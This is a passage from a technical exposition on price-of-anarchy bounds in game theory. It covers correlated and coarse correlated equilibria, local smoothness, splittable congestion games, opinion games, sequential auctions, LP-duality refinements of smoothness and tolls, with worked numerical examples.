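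The gain from correlation can also be unbounded in congestion games. Ashlagi and colleagues study games in which each player chooses one facility, and a facility's payoff does not rise as more players join. With two players, a mediator cannot improve on the best Nash equilibrium, but with three players and two facilities, the factor by which it can improve is unbounded. If the payoffs at two facilities fall linearly, this factor is at most $(1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$ for any number of players.

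## When does a bound reach correlated equilibria but not coarse correlated ones?

A bound can hold for correlated equilibria but fail for coarse correlated ones if its proof uses deviations that depend on the deviating player's own recommended strategy. In a correlated equilibrium, players hear their recommendations before deciding whether to follow them, but in a coarse correlated equilibrium they must decide first.

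As before, let $\delta_i$ be a rule that assigns a strategy to each piece of advice player $i$ might receive. No such rule lowers the player's expected cost in a correlated equilibrium. Suppose we can find rules for which every outcome $s$ satisfies

$$\sum_i C_i(\delta_i(s_i), s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

The proof of the extension theorem then works for correlated equilibria with $\delta_i(s_i)$ in place of $s^*_i$, and the bound is again $\lambda/(1-\mu)$. Smoothness, as Roughgarden defined it, is the special case in which $\delta_i$ always returns $s^*_i$. Allowing more rules can only improve the best bound, and sometimes improves it a lot. (Players who learn over time satisfy the same condition if they have no swap regret.)

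### A game with two numbers

Two players each choose a number $x_i$ between $-1$ and $1$, and player $i$ has the cost

$$C_i(x_1, x_2) = 1 + x_i^2 + (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

Each player wants a number close to zero and close to the other player's. The social cost is $2 + x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 2(x_1-x_2)^2$, which has its minimum of 2 at $(0,0)$.

Consider the rule "halve the number you are given". If each player alone applies it, their costs add up to

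$$2 + \tfrac32(x_1^2 + x_2^2) - 2x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\, C(s^*) + \tfrac12\, C(s).$$

With $\lambda = \mu = \tfrac12$ the bound is 1, so every correlated equilibrium has an expected cost of 2. All outcomes other than $(0,0)$ cost more than 2, so the only correlated equilibrium puts probability 1 on $(0,0)$. This is an equilibrium because a player facing a 0 does best to choose 0 too.

Now let a mediator toss one coin and set both numbers to 1 or both to $-1$. Each player's cost is 2, for a total of 4. A player who commits in advance to a fixed number $y$ has an expected cost of

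$$1 + y^2 + \tfrac12(y-1)^2 + \tfrac12(y+1)^2 = 2 + 2y^2,$$

which is never below 2. The coin toss is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated one, because a player who hears "1" can play $\tfrac12$ instead and lower its cost to $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 1.5$.

No coarse correlated equilibrium has a higher social cost than this one. Adding the two players' equilibrium conditions for the deviation of committing to 0 gives $\mathbb{E}(x_1-x_2)^2 \le 0$, so the two numbers must always match and the social cost is $2 + 2x_1^2 \le 4$. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 for correlated equilibria and 2 for coarse correlated ones, and no proof that uses only fixed deviations can give a bound below 2.

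### Small steps towards the optimum

Halving moves each player halfway to the optimum. Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, developed a method that uses very small steps instead. It applies when every point between two of a player's strategies is also a strategy, and each player's cost changes smoothly with its own strategy. We write $\nabla_i C_i(s)$ for the gradient of player $i$'s cost with respect to its own strategy.

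Suppose that player $i$, on hearing $s_i$, plays $s_i + \varepsilon(s^*_i - s_i)$. In a correlated equilibrium this does not lower its expected cost. Dividing the expected change by $\varepsilon$ and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero gives the step inequality

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_i C_i(s)\cdot(s^*_i - s_i)\big] \ge 0.$$

A game is locally $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth with respect to an optimum $s^*$ if, for every outcome $s$,

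$$\sum_i \Big[C_i(s) + \nabla_i C_i(s)\cdot(s^*_i - s_i)\Big] \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s),$$

where $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu < 1$. For a correlated equilibrium it follows that

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[C(s)] &\le \mathbb{E}\sum_i \Big[C_i(s) + \nabla_i C_i(s)\cdot(s^*_i - s_i)\Big] && \text{(step inequality, once per player)}\\
&\le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\,\mathbb{E}[C(s)] && \text{(local smoothness)},
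\end{aligned}$$

and so $\mathbb{E}[C(s)] \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}C(s^*)$.

The first line fails for coarse correlated equilibria because a player who opts out in advance has not heard $s_i$ and so cannot take a small step from it. In the two-number game, the left-hand side of the local smoothness condition is $2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is at most $C(s^*) = 2$, so the game is locally $(1,0)$-smooth and the bound is 1. But when the coin sets both numbers to 1, each player's gradient is 2 and the step towards the optimum is $-1$. The product of the two is $-2$, as it is when both numbers are $-1$, so the step inequality does not hold.

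If each player's cost is convex in its own strategy, the local bound is at least as good as the ordinary one. A convex curve lies above its tangents, so $C_i(s) + \nabla_i C_i(s)\cdot(s^*_i - s_i)$ is at most $C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})$, and any pair $(\lambda,\mu)$ that satisfies the ordinary smoothness condition also satisfies the local one. *Pathwise Smooth Splittable Congestion Games and Inefficiency* (Raimondo, 2019) gives a more general framework that includes both kinds of smoothness as special cases.

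The step inequality also explains why the two-number game has only one correlated equilibrium. The function

$$\Phi(x_1,x_2) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + (x_1-x_2)^2$$

is a potential for this game, since it changes by the same amount as a player's cost whenever that player alone changes its number. It is also strictly convex. Neyman (1997), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games*, considered games with convex strategy sets, bounded payoffs and a smooth concave potential. In terms of costs the potential is convex, and the theorem states that every correlated equilibrium is a lottery over outcomes with the lowest potential. If the potential is strictly convex and the strategy sets are compact, there is only one correlated equilibrium.

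To see why, let $s^*$ now be an outcome with the lowest potential. By convexity,

$$\Phi(s^*) \ge \Phi(s) + \sum_i \nabla_i\Phi(s)\cdot(s^*_i - s_i).$$

The potential has the same gradients as the players' own costs, so the step inequality implies that the last sum has an expected value of at least 0 in a correlated equilibrium. Hence $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s)] \le \Phi(s^*)$, and the mediator can only recommend outcomes with the lowest potential.

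Neyman's theorem does not apply to ordinary congestion games, because a player cannot choose a strategy halfway between two routes. The coin-tossing equilibrium of the two-link game can therefore fail to minimise the potential.

### Players who can divide their traffic

In a splittable congestion game, a player can split its traffic over several routes, as a delivery company with many vans might. Local smoothness gives good bounds for these games, and we can again check its condition one road at a time.

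Suppose player $i$ sends an amount $x_i$ along a road, out of a total of $x$, and would send $x^*_i$ out of $x^*$ in the optimum. Its cost on the road is $x_i\,c(x)$, which rises at the rate $c(x) + x_i c'(x)$ as it sends more. The road therefore contributes

$$x^* c(x) + c'(x)\sum_i x_i(x^*_i - x_i)$$

to the left-hand side of the local smoothness condition. Each product $x_i(x^*_i - x_i)$ is at most $(x^*_i)^2/4$, so the whole sum is at most $(x^*)^2/4$. It is therefore enough to find $\lambda$ and $\mu$ with

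$$x^* c(x) + \tfrac14 (x^*)^2 c'(x) \le \lambda\, c(x^*)\,x^* + \mu\, c(x)\,x.$$

For affine costs $c(x) = ax + b$, the pair $(1, \tfrac13)$ works, since the right-hand side minus the left is

$$\tfrac{a}{3}\big(x - \tfrac32 x^*\big)^2 + \tfrac{b}{3}\,x \ge 0.$$

The correlated price of anarchy is therefore at most $3/2$. This bound lies between 4/3, for a continuum of drivers, and 2.618, for players of different weights who cannot split their traffic.

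Roughgarden and Schoppmann proved that the local smoothness bound is the best possible for every set of cost functions that meets mild technical conditions. The bounds for polynomials with nonnegative coefficients are as follows.

| Highest degree | Players who can split | Players who cannot split, any weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.618 |
| 2 | 2.549 | 9.909 |
| 3 | 5.063 | 47.82 |

For degree 2 and above, the middle column is $\rho^{\,d+1}$, where $\rho = (1+\sqrt{d+1})/2$ is the load at which the left-hand side of the road inequality, with $c(x) = x^d$ and $x^* = 1$, equals the coefficient of $\mu$. The formula would give 1.457 for degree 1, but roads with constant costs require $\lambda \ge 1$, which raises the bound to 1.5.

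A game with 101 players comes close to 3/2. Each player has one unit of traffic and two home roads, which cost $x$ per unit of traffic at load $x$. A player's home route uses both of its home roads and a private toll road with a constant cost of 1.02. An away route uses one of the player's home roads and any two home roads of other players.

In the bad equilibrium everyone uses away routes. Each player sends half of its traffic over each of its home roads and spreads its away traffic evenly over the others' roads, with 0.01 on each. Every home road then carries 1.5 units, so each player's cost is $3 \cdot 1.5 = 4.5$. A player's marginal cost is $(1.5 + 0.5) + 2(1.5 + 0.01) = 5.02$ on an away route and $2(1.5 + 0.5) + 1.02 = 5.02$ on the home route, so nobody gains by shifting traffic. If everyone used the home route, each player's cost would be 3.02. The ratio is 1.49 and approaches 3/2 as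 the number of players grows.

Splitting traffic can also remove the loss. In the two-link game, a player who sends half of its traffic over each link has a cost of 1 whatever the other player does, so every coarse correlated equilibrium of the splittable version is optimal.

### Coarse correlated equilibria of splittable games

*Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality* (Nguyen, 2017) states that the same bounds hold for coarse correlated equilibria of all splittable congestion games, and *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) repeats this. Nguyen's condition on the cost functions is the same as local smoothness for a single road. But the proof also assumes, as part of the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium, that a player's marginal cost is on average no higher on the routes it uses than on the alternatives. The definition does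 not imply this, because it only rules out gains from fixed deviations.

For affine costs, the conclusion still holds. Let $m$ be the outcome in which each player sends its average amount of traffic along each route. With affine costs, the expected cost of a fixed plan depends only on the average loads of the other players. A player who commits to its part of $m$ therefore expects the cost $C_i(m)$, so in equilibrium $\mathbb{E}[C_i(s)] \le C_i(m)$. Summing over players gives $\mathbb{E}[C(s)] \le C(m)$. The total cost is a convex function of the loads, so $\mathbb{E}[C(s)] \ge C(m)$ as well, and the two are equal. Each player's expected cost is then exactly $C_i(m)$, and no other fixed plan does better, so $m$ is a pure equilibrium. Every coarse correlated equilibrium therefore costs the same as some pure one, and the bound 3/2 applies.

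The bound fails for quadratic costs. Suppose each home road in the 101-player game costs $x^2$ and there are no toll roads. For each player, a mediator tosses a coin to choose one of the player's home roads and tells the player to send its whole unit along away routes that use this road. The mediator spreads the players' away traffic so that each chosen road gets 0.5 units from the other players and each unchosen road gets 1.5. Every road therefore always carries 1.5 units. Each player's cost is $3 \cdot 1.5^2 = 6.75$, compared with 2 if everyone used their home route. The ratio is 3.375, which exceeds the bound of 2.549.

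A player who commits in advance does not know which of its home roads the others will crowd. Sending an amount $q$ along one of them costs

$$\tfrac{q}{2}\Big[\big(q+\tfrac12\big)^2 + \big(q+\tfrac32\big)^2\Big]$$

on average, and traffic on other players' roads costs at least 2.22 per unit. The best fixed plan puts about 0.56 on each home road and costs at least 6.9, so nobody opts out. A player who has heard the coin toss would disobey, because its marginal cost is about 9.8 on the recommended routes and only 7.5 on the home route.

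The bound of 9.909 for players who cannot split their traffic does cover this equilibrium. Its proof uses only fixed deviations, and the inequality it relies on also holds when players split their traffic.

### Opinions in a social network

Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren used the price of anarchy to study how people form opinions. Each person $i$ has a private opinion $t_i$ and expresses an opinion $z_i$, both of them numbers. Expressing something other than the private opinion has a cost, and so does disagreeing with friends:

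$$C_i(z) = (z_i - t_i)^2 + \sum_j w_{ij}(z_i - z_j)^2.$$

The weight $w_{ij} = w_{ji}$ measures how much $i$ and $j$ care about agreeing. Without its fixed cost of 1, the two-number game is the case of two friends whose private opinions are both 0 and whose weight is 1.

Bhawalkar, Gollapudi and Munagala brought local smoothness to opinion games, and for this version a short calculation is enough. Let $a$ be the gap between a person's expressed and private opinions, and $u$ the gap between two friends' expressed opinions, with $a^*$ and $u^*$ for the same gaps in the optimum. In the local smoothness condition, each person contributes $2aa^* - a^2$ to the left-hand side and each pair of friends contributes $2w\,uu^*$. With $\lambda = \tfrac34$ and $\mu = \tfrac13$, the right-hand side exceeds these by

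$$\tfrac34\big(a^* - \tfrac43 a\big)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac32 w\big(u^* - \tfrac23 u\big)^2,$$

neither of which can be negative. The correlated price of anarchy is therefore at most $\tfrac34 / \tfrac23 = \tfrac98$.

Two friends with private opinions 0 and 1 and a weight of $\tfrac12$ reach this bound. In equilibrium they express $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$, at a total cost of $\tfrac38$. The total would fall to $\tfrac13$ if they expressed $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, but neither moves that far because each ignores the benefit to the other.

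No finite bound holds for coarse correlated equilibria, because without the fixed cost of 1, the optimum of the two-number game costs 0 while the coin toss still costs 2.

The bound 9/8 also depends on influence running both ways. Suppose ten followers with private opinion 0 each want, with weight 1, to agree with a leader whose private opinion is 1, and the leader does not care about agreeing with them. In equilibrium the leader expresses 1 and the followers express $\tfrac12$, at a total cost of 5. If the leader expressed $\tfrac16$ and the followers $\tfrac1{12}$, the total would be $\tfrac56$, so the ratio is 6, and it grows with the number of followers. *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class of Directed Graphs in Opinion Formation Games* (2016) uses local smoothness to study networks with one-way influence.

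### Auctions held one after another

Deviations that depend on a player's own strategy are also useful when the steps are not small. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, apply them to auctions. A bidder's payoff $\Pi_i(s)$ is the value of what it wins minus its payment $P_i(s)$, and welfare $W(s)$ is the total value to the winners. Let $W^*$ be the highest possible welfare. Syrgkanis and Tardos call an auction $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if there are rules $\delta_i$, possibly randomised, with

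$$\sum_i \Pi_i(\delta_i(s_i), s_{-i}) \ge \lambda\, W^* - \mu\sum_i P_i(s)$$

for every outcome $s$. Welfare is the sum of payoffs and payments, so in a correlated equilibrium

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[W(s)] &= \mathbb{E}\sum_i \Pi_i(s) + \mathbb{E}\sum_i P_i(s)\\
&\ge \mathbb{E}\sum_i \Pi_i(\delta_i(s_i), s_{-i}) + \mathbb{E}\sum_i P_i(s)\\
&\ge \lambda\, W^* + (1-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i P_i(s).
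\end{aligned}$$

If $\mu \le 1$, expected welfare is at least $\lambda W^*$. If $\mu > 1$, it is at least $(\lambda/\mu)W^*$. The second bound also uses bidders' option to stay out of the auction, which means their payments are at most $W(s)$ on average.

In a first-price auction of a single good, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Let the bidder with the highest value $v$ deviate to a random bid $b$ with density $1/(v-b)$ between 0 and $(1-1/e)v$, while the others deviate to 0. If the current price is $p$, this bidder's expected payoff is at least

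$$\int_p^{(1-1/e)v} (v-b)\,\frac{db}{v-b} = \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)v - p.$$

The auction is therefore $(1-1/e,\,1)$-smooth, and welfare is at least 63 per cent of the maximum. These deviations do not depend on the bidders' current strategies, so the guarantee also holds for coarse correlated equilibria.

Now suppose that several goods are sold one after another in first-price auctions, and each bidder wants only one. A strategy is a plan that can respond to what happened in earlier auctions. Let $j$ be the good bidder $i$ gets in the optimal allocation. If bidder $i$ changed its behaviour before $j$ came up, its rivals might notice and bid more for $j$. So it follows its recommended plan until then, makes the random bid for $j$, and stops bidding. Its rivals have seen nothing unusual, so they bid for $j$ as they would have otherwise.

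The bidder may already have paid for earlier goods, but no more than $P_i(s)$. If $v_{ij}$ is its value for good $j$ and $p_j$ the price of $j$ in the outcome $s$, its expected payoff is at least

$$\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)v_{ij} - p_j - P_i(s).$$

Summed over the bidders, the prices and the earlier payments are each at most $\sum_i P_i(s)$. The sequence of auctions is therefore $(1-1/e,\,2)$-smooth, so every correlated equilibrium has at least $\tfrac12(1-1/e)$, or about 32 per cent, of the maximum welfare. This proof does not cover coarse correlated equilibria, because a bidder who opts out before hearing its plan cannot follow the plan while it waits.

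Syrgkanis and Tardos extend the guarantee to Bayes–Nash equilibria in which bidders know only their own values, provided the values are independent. In their proof, as in the one for congestion games with private types, each bidder samples values for its rivals to choose a target good. It also samples an imaginary value for itself and bids as if that value were real until the target good is auctioned. Syrgkanis and Tardos call this bluffing.

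## Exactly which distributions does a smoothness bound cover?

A smoothness bound covers every distribution over outcomes under which the players would save nothing in total if each switched alone to its strategy in $s^*$. Some players may gain from switching, as long as the others would lose at least as much. All coarse correlated equilibria meet this condition, but so do many distributions that some players would reject, and the best smoothness bound has to be high enough to cover those too. Nadav and Roughgarden proved this in *The Limits of Smoothness* (2010) using linear programming duality, which also shows how to sharpen the bound.

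### The worst distribution and the best pair

Fix an optimum $s^*$ and write $D(s) = \sum_i C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})$ for the sum of the players' costs when each deviates alone from $s$. The proof of the extension theorem uses the equilibrium condition only to get

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C(s)] \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[D(s)].$$

Nadav and Roughgarden call a distribution with this property an average coarse correlated equilibrium with respect to $s^*$. To find the costliest one, we solve a linear programme whose unknowns are the probabilities $\sigma(s) \ge 0$:

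$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & \sum_s \sigma(s)\,C(s)\\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_s \sigma(s) = 1,\\
& \sum_s \sigma(s)\,\big(C(s) - D(s)\big) \le 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The dual programme looks for the lowest upper bound that we can prove by combining the two constraints. It has a multiplier $B$ for the first constraint and a multiplier $z \ge 0$ for the second:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & B\\
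\text{subject to} \quad & B + z\,\big(C(s) - D(s)\big) \ge C(s) \quad \text{for every outcome } s.
\end{aligned}$$

Any $B$ and $z$ that satisfy the dual constraints give a valid bound. If we average the constraints over $\sigma$, the term with $z$ is at most zero, so $\mathbb{E}[C(s)] \le B$. By the duality theorem, the lowest such $B$ equals the highest expected cost.

Now let $\mu = 1 - 1/z$, so that $z = 1/(1-\mu)$, and let $B = \lambda C(s^*)/(1-\mu)$. Multiplying the dual constraint by $1-\mu$ gives

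$$\lambda\,C(s^*) + C(s) - D(s) \ge (1-\mu)\,C(s),$$

which rearranges to $D(s) \le \lambda\,C(s^*) + \mu\,C(s)$. This is the smoothness inequality. Searching for the best pair $(\lambda, \mu)$ is therefore the same as solving the dual. (The case $z = 0$ is the limit as $\mu$ goes to $-\infty$.) The best smoothness bound for a game is exactly the cost of its worst average coarse correlated equilibrium, divided by $C(s^*)$.

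A distribution outside this set can still have a low cost, but a smoothness argument does not show that it does.

### The crossing game

In the crossing game, let $s^*$ be the outcome in which car 1 stops and car 2 goes, which has cost 1. The table shows how much each driver's cost would fall if only that driver switched to their action in $s^*$. A negative number means the cost would rise.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | $C(s)$ | Car 1 saves by stopping | Car 2 saves by going | Total |
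|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Go | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go | Stop | 1 | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| Stop | Stop | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go | Go | 12 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The average condition requires the last column to be at most zero on average. Crashes cost the most, and each adds 5. The outcome (Go, Stop) subtracts 6, so five of those make up for six crashes. The worst distribution therefore has a crash with probability 6/11 and (Go, Stop) with probability 5/11. Its expected cost is

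$$\tfrac{6}{11}\cdot 12 + \tfrac{5}{11}\cdot 1 = 7.$$

The dual solution is $z = 1$ and $B = 7$, or $\lambda = 7$ and $\mu = 0$, which matches the robust price of anarchy found earlier.

In this distribution, car 1 always goes, at an expected cost of $36/11$. Stopping would reduce its cost to 1, a drop of $25/11$. Car 2's cost would rise by exactly $25/11$ if it switched to always going, so the two changes cancel. The distribution is still not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because car 1 can lower its own cost by switching. No coarse correlated equilibrium of the game costs more than 2.

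The two-link game has a robust price of anarchy of 5/3, also above its true value of 3/2, but for a different reason. Let $s^*$ put player 1 on A and player 2 on B. The worst average coarse correlated equilibrium has both players on A, both on B, or the reverse of $s^*$, with probability 1/3 each. Each player's expected cost is 5/3, and always using its link in $s^*$ would leave that cost unchanged, so the average condition holds for each player separately. A player who always used the other link would have an expected cost of only 4/3, but the average condition does not include that deviation.

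### A multiplier for each player

Nadav and Roughgarden refine smoothness by requiring that no player gains from switching to $s^*_i$, instead of adding up the gains and losses. The linear programme then has one constraint per player, and the dual has one multiplier $z_i \ge 0$ per player:

$$B + \sum_i z_i\,\big(C_i(s) - C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})\big) \ge C(s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Ordinary smoothness is the special case in which all the $z_i$ are equal.

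In the crossing game, the best choice is $z_1 = 11/6$ for car 1 and $z_2 = 0$ for car 2, which lowers the bound from 7 to $17/6 \approx 2.83$. This is still above the exact value of 2 because the bound compares car 2's cost only with the cost of always going, and car 2 would often do better by stopping. In the earlier proof of the exact value, both drivers deviate to Stop, which corresponds to $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ and $B = 2$.

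If we give each player a multiplier for every fixed strategy, we don't have to guess the right deviation. The dual then includes every condition in the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium, so its bound is always exact. In the two-link game, a multiplier of 1/2 on each link for each player is enough. A player's costs on the two links add up to 3, so the dual inequality becomes $B + C(s) - 3 \ge C(s)$. This holds with $B = 3$, which is 3/2 times the optimum. For correlated equilibria, the dual needs a multiplier for each combination of player, recommended strategy and replacement. The same method works for any equilibrium concept defined by linear inequalities of this form.

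Nadav and Roughgarden give an example where separate multipliers help. A heavy job of weight 2 and a light job of weight 1 each choose one of two machines. At loads 1, 2 and 3, machine 1 takes time 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and machine 2 takes time 1, 2 and 4. (They make machine 2 very slightly slower than this at load 1.) A job's cost is its weight times its machine's time. In $s^*$ the heavy job uses machine 1 and the light job uses machine 2, for a total cost of $4 + 1 = 5$.

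| Heavy job | Light job | $C(s)$ | Heavy job saves by switching to $s^*$ | Light job saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | Machine 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine 2 | Machine 1 | 5 | −2 | −3 |
| Machine 1 | Machine 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Machine 2 | Machine 2 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

With one shared multiplier, the best choice is $z = 7/9$, and the bound is $16/9 \approx 1.78$ times the optimum. With $23/24$ for the heavy job and $5/12$ for the light one, the bound is $49/30 \approx 1.63$. (The paper gives the optimum as 3, which is the sum of the times without the weights, but its ratios are correct for an optimum of 5.)

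The difference between the two bounds can be arbitrarily large. If machine 2 takes time 100 at load 3, the shared multiplier gives a bound of about 21, because the light job would lose so much by joining the heavy job on machine 2 that this loss can offset a large regret for the heavy job. With separate multipliers, the bound never exceeds 1.8, however slow machine 2 becomes.

Separate multipliers can help even in symmetric games, where all players have the same strategies and costs. The crossing game is symmetric, and separate multipliers lower its bound from 7 to $17/6$. Nadav and Roughgarden also remark, without giving the proof, that separate multipliers do not help in symmetric games. This holds if every player uses the same strategy in $s^*$, because we can then shuffle the players' roles at random, which leaves the expected total cost unchanged and gives every player the average saving.

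Separate multipliers also remove the dependence on the units chosen for each player's costs. If we double one player's costs in the equilibrium conditions, its incentives stay the same, but its gains and losses count twice as much in the average condition. Halving the multiplier $z_i$, which weights that player's costs relative to everyone else's, undoes this.

### Bilò's method for congestion games

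The programmes so far describe a single game. *A Unifying Tool for Bounding the Quality of Non-Cooperative Solutions* (Bilò, 2011) bounds a whole class of congestion games, using a linear programme whose unknowns are the coefficients of the resources' cost functions. The programme fixes which players use each resource in the equilibrium and in the optimum. It maximises the cost of the equilibrium, subject to the optimum costing at most 1 and no player gaining by switching to its strategy in the optimum. The dual has a multiplier for each player and an inequality for each kind of resource.

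This helps most when players differ. Suppose a lorry of weight 3 and a car of weight 1 play an affine congestion game, and the social cost is the unweighted sum of their travel times. Let $\gamma$ be the ratio we want to prove, and $z_L$ and $z_C$ the multipliers for the lorry and the car.

Consider a road with cost $x$ that only the lorry uses in equilibrium and only the car uses in the optimum. The lorry's cost on it is 3. The car's cost would be 4 if it joined the lorry there, but is 1 in the optimum. The dual inequality for this road is

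$$\gamma + 3z_L - 4z_C \ge 3.$$

If the lorry and car trade places, the inequality is

$$3\gamma + z_C - 4z_L \ge 1.$$

Both multipliers must be at least 1 because of the roads that nobody uses in the optimum. If both equal $z$, as in ordinary smoothness, the first inequality becomes $\gamma \ge 3 + z$, so the bound cannot be lower than 4. But $z_C = 1$ and $z_L = 21/13$ satisfy all the inequalities with $\gamma = 28/13 \approx 2.15$. The deviations are fixed strategies, so this bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria.

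Bilò points out that the dual solution also helps construct a matching bad game, because only resources whose inequalities hold with equality can be part of it. Three roads meet this condition here: the two above, and one that only the car uses in equilibrium and nobody uses in the optimum. Setting the coefficients so that neither player gains by switching gives the following game.

- Road A costs $4x$ and road B costs $3x$ at total weight $x$.
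- The lorry can use either road.
- The car can use A, or it can use B together with an access road that takes 13 minutes.

If the lorry takes A and the car takes B, their travel times are 12 and $3 + 13 = 16$ minutes. Neither travel time would change if that driver alone switched roads, so this is an equilibrium. The total is 28 minutes, but it would be $9 + 4 = 13$ if they swapped roads. The ratio is $28/13$, just below the worst value of 2.155 that van den Bosse and colleagues found for two players of any weights.

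Besides the players' incentives, the method can use other facts about an equilibrium, such as the inequality $\Phi(s) \le \Phi(s^*)$, which holds when $s$ is the outcome with the lowest potential. Each such fact becomes another constraint with its own multiplier. Bilò used this approach to obtain the first upper bounds on the price of stability for quadratic and cubic costs with players of equal weight. These bounds apply to a particular pure equilibrium, so they do not limit the cost of other equilibria.

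The programme grows quickly with the number of players, because each player may use a resource in the equilibrium, the optimum, both or neither, which gives $4^n$ kinds of resource for $n$ players. If the players have equal weight, we can shrink the programme by recording only how many of them use the resource in each outcome, but this can lose information. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* shows that this smaller programme gives a bound of 5/2 for two-player affine games, whose true price of anarchy is 2. The smaller programme includes a resource with two users in the equilibrium and one in the optimum, and it counts the deviating player as a third user. In a two-player game, the deviating player is already one of the two users. If we also record how many players use the resource in both outcomes, the bound is exactly 2.

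Bilò also used this method for the theorem in *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy* that pure and coarse correlated equilibria have the same worst case. The theorem covers the highest individual cost, which Bilò defines as the highest of the players' *expected* costs. It does not cover the expected load on the fullest link, so it is consistent with the example with 91 links, in which a mediator raised that load from 1 to 10 but every player's expected cost was just below 2.

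Nguyen instead applies duality to a linear programme for finding the optimum, which does not involve equilibria. The proof constructs a dual solution from the equilibrium, and this solution is valid only if the game satisfies the smoothness inequality. *Selfish, Local and Online Scheduling via Vector Fitting* (2025) uses similar proofs to bound the cost of scheduling games. The original proofs describe a mixed equilibrium by the probability that each job uses each machine and assume that the jobs choose independently. To cover coarse correlated equilibria, an appendix replaces these probabilities with the jobs' actual random choices, so the dual solution becomes random too.

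### Tolls

As the flat fee on the two links showed, ordinary smoothness can give poor bounds when players pay something that the social cost leaves out. Road tolls are an important case. Let $J_i(s)$ be player $i$'s travel time plus toll, and let $C(s)$ be the total travel time. An average coarse correlated equilibrium should then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i J_i(s)\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i J_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})\Big].$$

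If we maximise $\mathbb{E}[C(s)]$ under this condition and take the dual, the same substitution as before gives generalised smoothness, which Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden introduced in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*. Generalised smoothness adds $C(s) - \sum_i J_i(s)$ to the left-hand side of the ordinary smoothness inequality.

Ordinary smoothness instead uses $\mathbb{E}[C(s)]$ as the left side of the average condition. It therefore also covers distributions that would be acceptable only to drivers who ignore the tolls they already pay but count the tolls they would pay after switching.

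A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay that it causes the others. On a road with cost $x$ and $k$ users, the last driver to arrive adds 1 to the travel time of each of the other $k-1$, so everyone pays $k-1$ on top of a travel time of $k$. If $x$ drivers use the road in $s$ and $x^*$ use it in $s^*$, ordinary smoothness requires

$$x^*(2x+1) \le \lambda\,(x^*)^2 + \mu\,x^2.$$

The best pair is $(\tfrac{17}{5}, \tfrac25)$, which gives a bound of $17/3 \approx 5.67$. Generalised smoothness requires

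$$x^*(2x+1) - x(2x-1) + x^2 \le \lambda\,(x^*)^2 + \mu\,x^2,$$

and the pair $(3, 0)$ gives a bound of 3. Both bounds also hold for affine costs, and 3 is the exact value.

The three-player game with short and long strategies reaches this ratio if the travel time is $x$ on each resource $u$ and $2x$ on each resource $v$. When everyone uses the long strategy, each driver has a travel time of $1 + 4 + 4 = 9$ and a toll of $0 + 2 + 2 = 4$. A driver who switched alone to the short strategy would have a travel time of 8 and a toll of 5, which is the same total of 13, so it would not gain. The tolls make this outcome an equilibrium, because without them a driver would switch to reduce its travel time from 9 to 8. In the optimum, each driver's travel time is 3.

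Marginal-cost tolls make every equilibrium optimal for a continuum of negligibly small drivers. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* shows that with a finite number of drivers, these tolls can raise the worst-case ratio above its value without tolls.

| Highest degree of costs | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best constant toll | Best toll that varies with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 |
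| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 |

Each toll in the last two columns depends only on the cost function of its own road. The tolls can be computed with small linear programmes because generalised smoothness is exact for these games and the tolls can be added as unknowns. All the ratios also hold for coarse correlated equilibria. The method also handles rebates, which can make the players' costs add up to less than the social cost, a case where ordinary smoothness does not apply.

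*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) studies tolls that can depend on the whole network. With these tolls, the best ratios for degrees 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 5 and 15, the Bell numbers that count the ways to divide a set of two, three or four things into groups. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a better ratio in every game is NP-hard, even for a planner who can assign all the routes. Tolls that use only local information therefore come within 4 per cent of the best ratio that any practical method can guarantee.

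### The average condition as movement towards the optimum

The average condition also has a geometric meaning, which Ahunbay (2025), in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, describes. Let $x_i$ be the list of probabilities with which player $i$ chooses its strategies, and let $e_i$ be the list that puts probability 1 on $s^*_i$. The function

$$V(x) = \tfrac12 \sum_i \lVert x_i - e_i \rVert^2$$

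measures how far the players are from $s^*$. A player's expected cost is linear in its own probabilities, so if it moves a small fraction of the way towards $e_i$, it gets that fraction of the saving from a full switch. The average condition therefore says that small steps towards $s^*$, each evaluated with the other players staying put, do not lower the players' costs in total.

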